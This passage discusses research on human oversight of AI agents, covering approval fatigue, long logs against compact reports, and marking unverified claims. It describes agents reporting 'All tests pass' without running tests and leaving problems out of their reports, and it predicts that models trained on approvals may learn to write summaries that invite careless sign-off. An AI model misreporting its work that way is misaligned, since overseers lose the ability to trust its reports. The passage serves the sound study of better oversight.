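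Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them, and that users who have to approve one action after another stop paying attention. Long use of automation may also erode the skills that checking requires. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues offer no experiment showing this last step, so it remains a prediction. Some of their evidence for weaker critical thinking comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

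The counterargument is that detail helps only if people read it. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who had the plain trace still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list the volume of agent output as an obstacle to oversight, so their argument does not support showing everything.

A user can catch a mistake only if the display includes the clue and the user reads and understands it. Suppose one entry in a 60-entry log reveals an error. A person who reads 12 entries at random has a 20% chance of seeing it. If a report mentions one action in eleven, also at random, even a person who reads every word has only a 9% chance of seeing it. But if a checklist includes the clue 60% of the time and 90% of users read it, they will see it 54% of the time. In this example, a compact display can be less or more likely than the full log to reveal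 the error, depending on how well it selects what to show.

The agent is poorly suited to make that selection alone, because whatever led it to overlook a problem may also keep the problem out of its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claim about a result to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. A note beside "All tests pass" that the agent never ran the tests would be quick to read and spare the user a search through the log. HANSEL's display can expose a similar gap. When an agent named a bar near a Philadelphia museum from its own knowledge rather than a website, HANSEL had no evidence page to display.

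Mitchell and colleagues consider better displays necessary but not enough, since no screen layout removes the fatigue of a long session. They recommend taking breaks, rotating between tasks, reviewing related actions in one batch, and having users record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Recording a judgment first deliberately adds effort, so a higher workload rating would not count against it if people caught more errors.

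They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether reviewers catch them. If review time drops, this would help an employer tell whether checking has become easier or reviewers are doing less of it. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff.
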